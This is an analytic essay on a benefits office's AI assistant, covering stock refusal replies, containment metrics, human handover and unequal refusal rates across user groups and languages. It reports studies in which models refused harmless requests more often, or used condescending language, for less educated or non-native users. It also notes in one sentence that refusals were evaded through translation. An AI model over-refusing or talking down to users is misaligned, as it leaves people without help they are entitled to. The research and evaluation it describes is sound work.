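One of Ben-Shahar's own experiments supports his view. For *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) hired a market research firm to survey people about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which they might be expected to care about privacy. Each respondent saw the privacy notice in a randomly chosen format. Simplifying the notice by recommended methods had little or no effect on how well people understood it, how much they revealed or what rights they thought they had. The researchers expected readers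 to be sceptical because the result matched what Ben-Shahar already believed. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they sent colleagues a draft of the paper before collecting the data, so that nobody could accuse them of shaping the study around its results.

The laboratory objection is serious for the mortgage tests, because supervisors handed people a form and asked questions about it for up to an hour, while real borrowers can sign without reading. A clearer document doesn't help people who never open it, and the UK's Behavioural Insights Team cites estimates ranging from less than 1% to about 20% for the share of people who open a company's terms or privacy policy online.

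It doesn't apply to the tax-credit study, in which people received real letters at home and claimed real money. The gain there is hard to reconcile with a general claim that simplification fails. *Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, argues that "the absence of total success is not the same thing as failure". By that standard, a mailing that more than doubles claims is a success even though most recipients ignore it.

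Ben-Shahar's explanation accounts for much of the difference between these results. The tax authority had already worked out who was probably eligible, so recipients had no difficult choice to make and only had to ask for the money. A borrower comparing two loans has to weigh an interest rate against fees and penalties, and may understand every term without knowing which loan is better.

Stock replies can ask people to make simple or difficult decisions. Plain wording helps with a simple instruction such as "Call this number before the date on your letter." "You can appeal or submit a new application" is also plain, but a claimant who picks the wrong option might lose months of payments, and explaining the difference properly would take far more than four sentences. The Cato Institute's *Too Much Information*, a review of the book, reports the book's view that people facing important decisions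 need good advice more than information. When a claimant has to choose between appealing and reapplying, the office should use its four sentences to help them reach an adviser.

The privacy experiment suggests that people may skip a disclaimer however simple it is. Participants had come to answer a survey, and the notice was incidental to that. A sentence about the limits of automated information is similarly incidental for someone who wants to know about their food benefit. Claimants are more likely to read the main instruction in a stock reply, because it appears where they expected an answer and there is nothing else to read. If the lawyers insist on a disclaimer, it should at least come after the instruction.

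### What fixed text gives up

A claimant who doesn't understand an assistant's answer can ask for a simpler one, but a stock reply is worded the same for a lawyer and for someone who reads below Level 1. How much is lost depends on how well language models explain things.

Researchers at Google ran one of the largest tests of text simplification, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions that a model had simplified. The 31 texts came from fields such as law, finance and medicine. Readers of the simplified versions got 3.9 percentage points more of the multiple-choice questions right. They also rated the texts 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale.

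That gain is much smaller than the 17 to 19 points in the mortgage tests. The comparison is rough because the readers and questions were different, but the aims also differed. Google's model was supposed to preserve nearly all the content, while the designers of the FTC's form decided which information borrowers could do without. Staff who write a stock reply can also decide what to leave out.

Medical studies suggest the same, with weaker measurements. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, a randomised trial, patients understood an AI-simplified report of a brain scan significantly better than the radiologist's original. The prompt, "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?", was close to what a patient might type. In two other randomised experiments, *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* found that simplified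 texts made people feel they understood more, but the researchers note that objective tests of knowledge are still needed. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, covers 12,922 simplified reports, but only 387 lay people helped judge them.

Models don't always write simply, even on request. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, 2026) cites a study in which answers about a respiratory condition stayed at a 12th- to 14th-grade reading level after a request to simplify them. The lawyers' stock reply is at about the same level. Without explicit instructions on style, an assistant may therefore write answers that are no easier to read than the stock reply that replaces them.

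The trials by Google and the MRI researchers compared simplified text with difficult originals. A fairer test for the office would compare a model's explanation with a plain reply that staff had written and tried out on readers. Without that test, nobody can measure how much less a stock reply helps claimants. The difference is probably small when every claimant has the same question, as on the morning of a late payment, and much larger when someone's circumstances are unusual.

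### Errors that simplifying introduces

A text can become easier to read because it has lost something important. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) describes a persistent trade-off in which systems that make text very readable often introduce inaccuracies, change the meaning or omit information.

*JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal sentences, sorts such errors into types. One is leaving out an essential fact, such as the maximum amount an insurance policy covers. Another is switching between terms. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout keeps the text consistent, but using both may leave readers wondering whether they are different things. The office's reply would have the same problem if it used "claim", "case" and "application" to mean one thing.

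Models also add information when they simplify. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) examined simplification between English and French and found that additions were the main kind of error. One source described a recording of a baby's heart rate "on admission". The model explained that staff make this recording when the mother arrives in the delivery room, which is plausible but wasn't in the reference text. In a benefits reply, an equally natural addition, such as "You will hear from us within ten days", would be a promise the office hadn't made.

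Newer systems do better than this list of faults suggests. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports on a competition in which the most fluent systems were generally also highly accurate. The organisers still urge caution, because people act on health information and even a rare error can do harm. A rare error in a reply about benefits can also do harm, because people act on the deadlines it gives.

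Staff can catch such errors in fixed text because they review it in advance. A model can therefore write the first draft of each stock reply, perhaps in ten versions, and a caseworker can check the drafts for missing deadlines, changed terms and invented promises. This takes an afternoon and uses the model's skill at rewording without exposing claimants to its errors.

### Testing a reply on readers

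These experiments tested court instructions, forms, letters, notices and reports, not a chatbot's stock reply. Most of the documents were much longer than four sentences, and all of them contained the information that readers needed. A blocked claimant has just failed to get an answer in the middle of a conversation. They may be irritated, or may mistake the refusal for a decision on their claim, which wouldn't happen with a mortgage form. The experiments are good evidence that rewriting can improve understanding, and that a design can fail in ways its authors don't foresee. They don't provide a figure for D, the value of the stock reply, or for how much a rewrite would raise it.

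The office therefore has to run its own test, which can be simple. The reader sees a realistic question and the stock reply in a copy of the assistant, on a phone if that is what most claimants use. The reply stays on the screen so that the reader doesn't have to rely on memory. An interviewer then asks three questions aloud and records the answers. In *Toward Understandable Jury Instructions*, examiners similarly asked 314 people short-answer questions individually.

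| Question | A right answer | A dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| "In your own words, what just happened?" | "It couldn't answer my question." | "They turned down my claim." |
| "What would you do next?" | "Call the number on my letter." | "Wait to hear from them." |
| "When would you do it?" | "Before the deadline." | "Whenever I get round to it." |

The interviewer should test whether people understood the reply as well as ask whether it was clear, because people can misread something and still feel that they understand it. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* measured both by having patients rate the clarity of medical documents and answer multiple-choice questions about them. For a stock reply, open questions are better than multiple choice, because a list of options that includes "Call the number on my letter" gives the answer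 away.

Before the first interview, the office should write down which answers it will accept and set a pass mark. It could reasonably require that at least 80% of readers answer all three questions correctly and that no more than 5% give a dangerous answer to any of them. An average score would be a worse standard because it can hide people who understood almost nothing. Lacko and Pappalardo also reported the share of people who got at least 70% of the questions right, which was 29% with the old forms and 80% with the prototype. The prototype was a three-page mortgage form, so a four-sentence reply about a phone call should achieve a similar result.

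Small rounds of testing are best for finding faults. The CFPB went through ten rounds of interviews and revisions before its large test. Eight or ten readers are enough to show that a phrase is confusing, but too few to show that a reply passes. If 17 of 20 readers succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 64% to 95%. If 85 of 100 succeed, it runs from 77% to 91%, so the true rate could still be below 80%. The office would need 88 successes out of 100 for the whole interval to be above 80%. It could also show the old reply to a randomly chosen half of the readers to see whether the new one is better.

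The sample must include readers with low literacy, and they must pass as a group on their own. If they make up 26% of readers and 95% of everyone else passes, the overall rate can reach 80% even though only 37% of the weaker readers understand the reply. An online panel will miss many of them, so the office should recruit in its own waiting room and through adult education classes. It should identify them with a short reading test, because years of schooling are a poor substitute and people may be embarrassed to say that they read badly. A sample of 100 with 26 weaker readers is too small for a precise estimate of how that group does, so the office should recruit more of them.

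The last step is to ask readers to do what the reply tells them, up to the point of dialling. Some readers would be unable to follow the rewritten reply, despite its grade of 4.0. People who already receive benefits can find the number on their last letter, but someone who has never applied won't have a letter.

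## Measuring whether people get help or give up

A claimant who has found the phone number that the reply mentions and is about to call will close the chat, but one who can't find the number will probably close it too. The assistant's log records both as conversations that ended without a human agent, and both count as good results under one of the most common measures in customer service.

### Containment and resolution

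Customer service managers use "deflection" to mean keeping a request from reaching a human agent. They track it with the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without an agent, whether or not the problem was solved. Resolution means the user's problem was solved, and abandonment means the user gave up.

Suppose 1,000 claimants get a stock reply, and 300 solve their problem with it, 200 reach an agent and 500 give up. Containment, the share who never reach an agent, is 80%, but only 30% solved their problem with the reply. The table compares this reply with two others, assuming that agents solve 90% of the problems that reach them.

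| | Original reply | Phone number removed | Direct line added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve it from the reply | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Reach an agent | 200 | 50 | 450 |
| Give up | 500 | 650 | 250 |
| Containment | 80% | 95% | 55% |
| Resolved by any channel | 48% | 34.5% | 70.5% |

The worst reply has the highest containment rate, which is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human agent. A manager with a containment target has an incentive to remove the phone number, and the monthly report would show an improvement.

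### Half a million shop chats

Real chat records have the same limitation. Astvansh (2025), in *Insights from Customers’ Chats with Bots and Human Agents*, studied customer-service chats at a US shoe retailer from September 2020 to August 2021. The retailer supplied 545,987 transcripts, of which 478,781 were usable. Customers started 438,712 of those with a basic chatbot, which passed 22% of them to an agent, for a containment rate of 78%.

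The transcripts don't show what happened after the other 341,879 chats. Some customers presumably checked an order and left satisfied, while others may have phoned the shop or bought their shoes elsewhere. Another 60,862 records were empty because the customer closed the chat before it loaded. Counting all of those as bot chats would have raised containment to 81%, even though these customers never saw a message.

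Astvansh measured whether agents and the bot wrote mainly about the customer's topic. Agents did so in 57.8% of chats and the bot in 42.9%. The measure is crude, since even trained agents missed the topic in about two in five chats, but it suggests that the bot often replied off topic. The bot averaged about 65 words per chat, and agents about 20.

Shipping and payment came up in agents' messages but not in the bot's, and Astvansh concludes from this that customers prefer a person for those questions. The same pattern would appear if the bot had nothing prepared on those topics, so these customers may not have had a choice. The retailer's bot also predates assistants built on large language models, and it probably had more in common with a set of stock replies than with the kind of assistant whose answers they replace.

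Some experiments that Astvansh reviews help explain why people react badly. Castelo and colleagues (2023) found that customers rate a bot lower because they think the company is saving money at their expense. The effect disappeared when the company shared the savings through a discount, and reversed when the bot gave better service than a person. Crolic and colleagues found that angry customers were less satisfied with a bot that had a human name and picture than with one without them. An office whose assistant has a friendly name might leave the name off the stock reply.

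### The Social Security phone agent

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, runs an assistant much like the invented office's. In April 2025 it put an AI agent on its national phone line. *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General that a senator requested, describes a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. The line received 93.5 million calls in the year to September 2025, the period the audit covers.

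| What happened to the call | Calls |
|---|---|
| Automated service handled it | 34.7 million |
| An employee handled it | 33.1 million |
| It ended without service | about 25 million |

SSA adds the first two rows together and calls the total "customers served." The auditors found SSA's published figures accurate and concluded that service had improved. But the first row is a containment figure. It counts callers who got an automated response and never went on to an employee, and some of them may have learned nothing useful.

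SSA's figure for resolution covers only the second row. In a survey after their calls, 87% of the callers who responded said SSA had resolved their issue at the first contact. SSA doesn't offer that survey to people who deal only with the automated service. They make up about half of the customers it counts as served. They can leave feedback on the website, but it is combined with feedback about every other channel.

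The count of automated calls was unreliable until April 2025 because the Social Security Administration (SSA) counted each automated response, so one caller with two questions could count twice. An SSA table lists 24.7 million automated calls for October to April, or 3.5 million a month. Subtracting that from the audit's total leaves about 2 million a month for the last five months of the year. Call volumes fell too, but the change in counting probably explains much of the drop. In those five months, 3.8 million callers also hung up inside the automated menu without giving a response or completing a task.

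Accounts of individual calls supply some of the detail missing from the totals. AARP, the organisation for older Americans, made about 25 test calls, which it describes as unscientific, for *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. When one caller asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended the website and added, "If you're finished, feel free to hang up." A caller who gives up at that point hangs up, just as a satisfied caller does. Kristen Dama, a legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP that the bot disconnected some of her clients after it classed their question as answered. She also said that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

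KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes John McGing, a former SSA employee, who called to ask how his son could avoid being overpaid. The bot gave him generic answers whatever he said, and he reached a person only after the bot seemed to malfunction. SSA would count that call in its statistics as handled by an employee.

The agency's main measure of waiting, "average speed of answer," is also easy to misread because it counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Most people who reached an employee did so through a callback. In September 2025 the published average was 7 minutes, but people who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and people who chose a callback waited just over an hour. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), the agency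 and its commissioner had used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably.

The published measures improved greatly in 2026. The Social Security Administration (2026) announced an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports 5.6 minutes for the whole year to September and says that call routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls. Neither source gives the share of automated callers who got what they needed. SSA employees served 22.9 million callers from October 2025 to April 2026, 31% more than in the same months a year earlier, so more people reached a human being even as waits got shorter. About a quarter of calls still ended without service from either an employee or the automated system.

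Like SSA, the IRS has this gap. Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found the IRS's chatbot data too unreliable to show whether the chatbots work.

### Complaints about bank chatbots

The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance*, published in June 2023, shows what can happen to people who count as successes under a containment rate. The agency reviewed the market and read customer complaints it had received. The ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and about 37% of the US population had interacted with one in 2022. Most of these bots followed simple rules and picked from preset responses.

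The report's best-known term is "doom loop", in which a customer keeps getting the same unhelpful replies with no way to reach a person. One customer had a credit card payment due that day, but the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". The customer expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another had received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe. The chatbot kept telling them to log in, but they had no account.

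Some bots recognised that a customer was disputing a charge only if the customer used particular words. Otherwise, they repeated the account information the customer was trying to correct. The CFPB thought this was especially hard on people with limited English. A benefits claimant who writes "this letter is wrong" may have the same trouble if the assistant recognises only the word "appeal".

Complaints show that these failures happen but not how often, because people whose chatbot worked have no reason to complain. The report also came out when banks had barely begun to use large language models. It is good evidence of how a loop harms someone, but a poor guide to how often that happens at a modern service.

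The CFPB's report is research and binds no one, though it reminds banks that existing consumer law applies to their chatbots. The agency now labels its press release on the report as archived content that may be outdated, but the report was still on its website in July 2026. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, though the withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists among them an opinion on customers' requests for information from large banks and credit unions. The report's findings about loops therefore still stand, but they have less regulatory pressure behind them than in 2023.

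### What customers say they would do

A bad experience with a chatbot may also make people less willing to use one again. Gartner (2026), a consultancy that sells advice on customer service, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Another 2026 Gartner release uses the same survey, so it isn't independent evidence.

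These are statements about what people would do, and the same survey gives a reason to distrust them. Of the same customers, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their most recent dealings with a company, but only 7% had used one. Part of the gap is because some were never offered a chatbot. Still, people who overstate their willingness to use a chatbot may also overstate their determination to avoid one. Benefits claimants also have less freedom than shoppers, because they can't take their claim to a competitor.

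Customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot, which is more worrying for the office. A claimant who reads "I can't help with that request" can paste the question into a general-purpose chatbot and get an answer the office never checked, so withholding a doubtful draft doesn't protect that claimant from a wrong answer.

### Following claimants after a stock reply

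An office can learn much more than a survey company can, because it keeps records on its claimants. The first step is to link the chat to what happens next. The case number does this for people who have signed in. For everyone else, the stock reply can include a short code that staff ask for when someone calls or visits. The chat log alone would miss a lot, since Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Dismantle Service “Doom Loops”* (2024) reports that 30% of customers use three or more channels.

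The office then looks at the week after each stock reply.

| What the records show | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| One call, after which staff close the matter | The reply worked as a referral |
| The same question two or more times | The reply or the referral failed |
| No contact, but the claimant files the right form | The reply was enough |
| Nothing at all | The claimant found help elsewhere or gave up |

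If the reply tells people to call, the first call is a success, and only further contacts about the same problem suggest failure. A low number of repeat contacts isn't always a good sign, because people who give up stop contacting anyone.

To split up the last row, the office has to ask the claimants in it. It could phone 200 of them (people in crisis need a different kind of follow-up). Suppose 100 pick up and 60 of those say they solved the problem. The true share among the 200 is then between 30%, if nobody who missed the call solved it, and 80%, if everyone did. Reporting 60% would assume that people who missed the call solved the problem at the same rate as people who answered.

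The office should show each person one of two versions of the reply at random and compare what people do. The tax-credit mailings described earlier worked this way. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because a late payment in the week a new reply starts could also change what people do. Laboratory ratings of refusals can't replace a randomized test, because the participants had no benefits at stake.

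The office should randomise by person so that each claimant always sees the same version. It should also choose the outcome in advance, such as "solved through any channel within seven days". If it simply chose the version with higher containment, it might select the one without a phone number. The number of claimants needed depends on the difference the office wants to detect. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

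| Change in the outcome | People needed in total | Time at 2,440 stock replies a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | about 710 | 9 days |
| 48% to 53% | about 3,130 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 48% to 50% | about 19,600 | 8 months |

The times are based on each reply going to a different person. The office must also wait another week for the last outcomes. Large rewrites are therefore worth testing, but not changes as small as replacing "please call" with "call".

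The office can use the same method to test its decision to withhold drafts. A draft right at the office's 8% threshold is worth the same as the stock reply, so for drafts close to the threshold, the office can randomly show one or the other without expecting to make anyone worse off. If claimants who see the stock reply do much worse, the office has overrated that reply and should block fewer drafts. The test should leave out questions about deadlines and follow people for longer than a week, since a wrong answer about eligibility may come to light only when the office asks for its money back.

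### Handing over to a person

For many blocked questions, the best a stock reply can do is direct the person asking to someone who can answer. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) compares a chatbot to a gatekeeper, which deals with some requests and diverts the rest to a live agent. If the handover is bad, they have to start again.

The reply itself should include a visible link or button for reaching a human agent. Callers to the US Social Security Administration can try to get past the bot by saying "agent", but Christopher Sladdin of Gartner points out that customers often don't know what to say. The software should send the agent the conversation, the blocked draft with a clear warning, and the reason it was blocked. An agent who knows the rules can often confirm or correct the draft in seconds.

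The agent also needs the power to fix the problem. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a randomised experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. AI suggestions helped agents reply 22% faster and show more empathy. But customers complaining again about the same unsolved problem, such as repeated delivery failures, felt hardly any better.

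In the experiment, when an agent replied very quickly to customers whom a bot had already failed, they suspected that they were still talking to a bot, and a longer delay improved their mood. Deliberately slowing agents down seems a poor use of a claimant's time. An opening line that gives the agent's name and mentions the claimant's actual question might remove the suspicion without the delay, though the experiment's summary doesn't report a test of that.

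If nobody is free, the office can offer a callback, but it has to keep the promise. SSA cancelled any callbacks it hadn't made by the end of the day and gave no estimate of how long a callback would take. An 84-year-old woman in Alaska, whose payments had stopped after she changed banks, told AARP that her callback never came. A senator's office eventually resolved the problem.

Operators reply that agents are expensive and that every extra call makes everyone else wait longer. The second point is stronger than it sounds. In the simplest queueing formula, which treats the whole call centre as one fast agent,

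average wait = (calls per hour ÷ capacity) ÷ (capacity − calls per hour)

Suppose the benefits office can take 200 calls an hour and gets 180. If all 2,440 people who see a stock reply each month called the office during its 176 monthly opening hours, they would add about 14 calls an hour.

| Extra calls per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 minutes |
| 5 | 3.7 minutes |
| 14 | 9.7 minutes |

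An 8% increase in calls more than triples the wait, including for claimants who never used the assistant. If the check blocked 0.5% of harmless questions instead of 2%, as in the middle row, the office would show 948 stock replies a month, which would add only about 5 calls an hour. Reducing false triggers shortens the queue without hiding the phone number. The office can also give priority to people who have a deadline or have had a second question blocked, and offer the rest a callback.

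The argument that stock replies save money is weaker. The CFPB cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction. If stock replies keep 80% of 2,440 people from reaching staff, the office saves about $1,370 a month, most of it from claimants who gave up. A call about benefits surely costs more than the average call, but even if each avoided call saved $10, the monthly total would be under $20,000. Companies also find such savings hard to achieve. In a separate Gartner survey, only 24% of customer-service leaders could show a positive financial return on their AI projects.

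SSA's own improvement also depended on people. From July 2025 it moved about 1,000 field-office employees to the phone line each day, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Those employees weren't serving visitors on those days, and the auditors didn't check the effect on field offices. The agency was already short of staff. It lost about 7,500 employees in the year to January 2026, according to CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*.

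The law guarantees access to a person only in some settings. In 2024 Gartner predicted that the EU would create a general "right to talk to a human" in customer service by 2028. A narrower right already exists under an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which took effect in June 2026. Consumers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool can ask for a person before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. EU data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention when software alone makes a significant decision about them. Declining to answer a question usually isn't such a decision, and neither right covers a claimant at a US benefits office.

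## Checking who bears the cost

So far the benefits office has measured false triggers, understanding and resolution for all its claimants together. An average can look acceptable while one group does much worse. Lawyers use the term "disparate impact" when a neutral rule burdens one group markedly more than another. Showing the stock reply whenever a draft fails the check is a neutral rule, but it can affect Spanish speakers this way without anyone intending it.

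### How small gaps multiply

Suppose the 2% false-trigger rate used so far holds only for questions in English, and the rate in Spanish is 5%. Spanish speakers are also less likely to understand the reply, because the translation is poor. Those who do understand it are less likely to find help, because few of the staff who answer the phone speak Spanish.

| Per 10,000 harmless questions | English | Spanish |
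|---|---|---|
| False triggers | 200 | 500 |
| Understand the reply | 140 (70%) | 200 (40%) |
| Then find help | 112 (80%) | 100 (50%) |
| Left without help | 88 | 400 |

Spanish speakers get 2.5 times as many false triggers as English speakers. They are also about 1.8 times as likely to end up without help after one (80% versus 44%). Combined, these differences make Spanish speakers about 4.5 times as likely to be left without help by a false trigger.

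The office could easily miss this. If it counted the people who got help after a false trigger, it would find 112 English speakers and 100 Spanish speakers, which looks almost equal. If a tenth of its questions are in Spanish, its overall false-trigger rate is 2.3%, and only 1.2% of harmless questions end without help.

The next table shows what happens if the office brings Spanish speakers up to the English level at one step or more.

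| Change for Spanish speakers | Left without help |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| 80% of those who understand find help | 340 |
| 70% understand the reply | 325 |
| Both of these | 220 |
| 200 false triggers instead of 500 | 160 |
| All three | 88 |

A better translation alone helps 75 people, because half of those who understand the reply still can't find help. Spanish-speaking phone staff alone help 60. Doing both helps 180, more than the sum of the two gains. Reducing false triggers helps 240, because those claimants never need the reply or the phone line.

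The gap also affects when the office should withhold an answer. If finding help is worth as much as a correct answer, the stock reply is worth 0.56 of a correct answer to an English speaker and 0.2 to a Spanish speaker. If a wrong answer does 9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the office should withhold an English draft when its chance of being wrong is above 4.4%, and a Spanish draft when it is above 8%. Yet the office blocks harmless Spanish questions 2.5 times as often as harmless English ones. Some of the extra blocks may be justified if Spanish drafts are wrong more often. But showing Spanish speakers riskier answers is a poor way to treat them fairly, and the office would do better to make the Spanish stock reply more useful.

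### Refusals that depend on who is asking

A gap can begin with the model, before the check. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and school science. They asked each question both without a biography of the user and with a short one that varied the supposed user's education, command of English and country of origin.

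| Model | Refused with no biography | Refused for a less educated, non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Only Claude refused these users more often. But all three models were less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English, so these users could get worse answers even when the model didn't refuse.

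Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The share was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. Claude told one user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same kinds of question correctly for other users.

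One advantage of a stock reply is that it can't talk down to some claimants and not others. But a condescending refusal contains nothing dangerous and no unsupported facts, so it would probably pass the check. To spare claimants such messages, an office has to look for refusals among the drafts that pass and either replace them or ask the model to try again.

The three models date from 2024 or earlier, and all have successors. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies can caricature people and exaggerate the results. Few claimants would introduce themselves with a biography like these, but an assistant can pick up the same details from earlier messages or from an account record that the office's software adds to the question.

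The closest retests on newer models changed the design. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two small open models complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, white or Singaporean. Others gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English without stating who was asking. Stating a Black identity raised refusals. The dialect prompts cut refusals to almost zero, but the answers were more negative about sensitive subjects. The researchers didn't vary education or command of English, so they neither confirmed nor overturned the earlier result.

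Larger models also react to personal details. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks when it had no biography of the user, 38.1% when it had one, and 46.0% when the biography mentioned a mental health condition. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 11.4%, 13.1% and 15.9%. The tasks came from a safety test, so the rates don't carry over to a benefits office, but the increases show that the problem didn't end with the models of 2024.

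Weak English can lower the quality of an answer even when the user gives no personal details. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated Chinese users' writing requests into English at different levels of fluency and sent a sample of prompts to 34 open models. They scored fluency on several four-point scales for features such as vocabulary and organisation. Each extra point on one of these scales raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. The effect of any one feature is small, but a claimant with limited English may score low on all of them. Poorly organised or vaguely worded requests were a larger problem than spelling and grammar mistakes, which the models mostly handled well.

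The filter may also treat people differently than the model does. Haq and Saldías cite earlier work in which detectors of harmful content disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English. The filter might block the model's answer to a claimant who writes that way. Filters may matter more as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but that Fable's filters would still block some harmless uses.

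The office can reduce the risk by sending the model only the personal details that the answer depends on, which for a food benefit would include household size but not schooling. It can then test whether details that claimants volunteer change the answers by running the same questions with and without a sentence such as "I left school at 14."

### Mixed evidence on language

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of refusals across languages, found small differences between languages on average but large ones within individual models. The researchers sent 768 requests in eight languages to 24 models. Most were for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's without breaking the law, for example by winning an appointment to a post. The rest were requests a cautious assistant might decline for other reasons.

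Across the 22 models with usable output in every language, average refusal rates differed by at most 5 percentage points between the eight languages for any type of request. But most models refused requests in some languages much more often than in others. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers randomly swapped the language labels on each model's refusals. The gap between a model's most and least refused languages was about 1.5 to 2 times as large, measured in odds, before the swap as after it. The same was true of requests that had nothing to do with power.

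The average hid these gaps because different models refused more often in different languages. One model's ranking of the eight languages by refusal rate was almost no help in predicting another's. When Martorell and colleagues gave more weight to widely used models, one type of request was refused more often in Hindi and French than in English, but that difference largely disappeared when they left out one popular model.

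The benefits office uses one model, so an average over 22 models offers it little reassurance. The researchers examined five models more closely, and these refused 16.0% of the power-related requests in English, 17.0% in Spanish and 24.2% in Hindi. An office serving Hindi speakers would see a problem that might not appear in an office serving English and Spanish speakers.

Open models show even sharper contrasts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often three of them refused harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

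| Language | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14.3% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 7.5% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Bengali | 5.2% | 44.3% | 20.8% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| Dutch | 14.6% | 38.9% | 4.8% |

Amharic has the highest refusal rate of the five languages with Llama and the lowest with Olmo. Olmo refuses Dutch prompts six times as often as Amharic ones, even though Dutch has far more text online, so an office can't predict which languages a model will refuse most from how common they are. Extra safety training in many languages can nearly close these gaps. After it, Apertus refused none of these prompts in any of the five languages, and Llama refused at most 1.2%.

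Sometimes English speakers lose out. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity, which suggests that the model was reacting to particular English words. Google's Gemini refused nothing in either language.

Models rarely refused medical questions in any language tested. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models in nine languages and counted only replies that declined outright and gave no substantive information. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, but none in English or Spanish. The other three refused 0.06% or less overall. These were exam-style questions, which are less likely to trigger a refusal than the prompts in the other tests.

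*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models didn't clearly refuse harmless prompts more often in African languages than in English, but did give more off-target answers to those in African languages.

Martorell and colleagues also review research in which people got unsafe requests past a model's refusals by translating them into less common languages. The same claimants can therefore have harmless questions blocked too often and still be poorly protected from harmful answers. Almost all of this evidence is about refusals by models, and the office's filter could have different gaps.

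### How a stricter threshold can widen a gap

If an office learns that its Spanish drafts are less accurate, raising the confidence score a draft needs to pass can widen the gap in accuracy. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied systems that decline when their confidence is low, using five image and text datasets. When the systems declined more cases, overall accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and for some groups accuracy fell on the cases still answered.

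A higher threshold removes answers with middling confidence, whether right or wrong, and leaves those that are confidently right or confidently wrong. Accuracy therefore rises quickly for a group with few confident errors, but for a group with many, the threshold removes correct answers and leaves the errors.

A confident error could occur at the benefits office when a claimant uses the Spanish word *renta*, which can mean rent or income. If the claimant asks about help with the rent and the search finds the page on income, the model may write a draft that matches that page perfectly. A grounding check will give the draft a high score because it compares the draft with the page, not with what the claimant meant.

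Suppose the office writes 1,000 drafts in each language and then raises its threshold.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Right if the office shows every draft | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Right among drafts that pass the stricter check | 588 of 600 (98%) | 328 of 400 (82%) |
| Correct drafts withheld | 312 | 472 |

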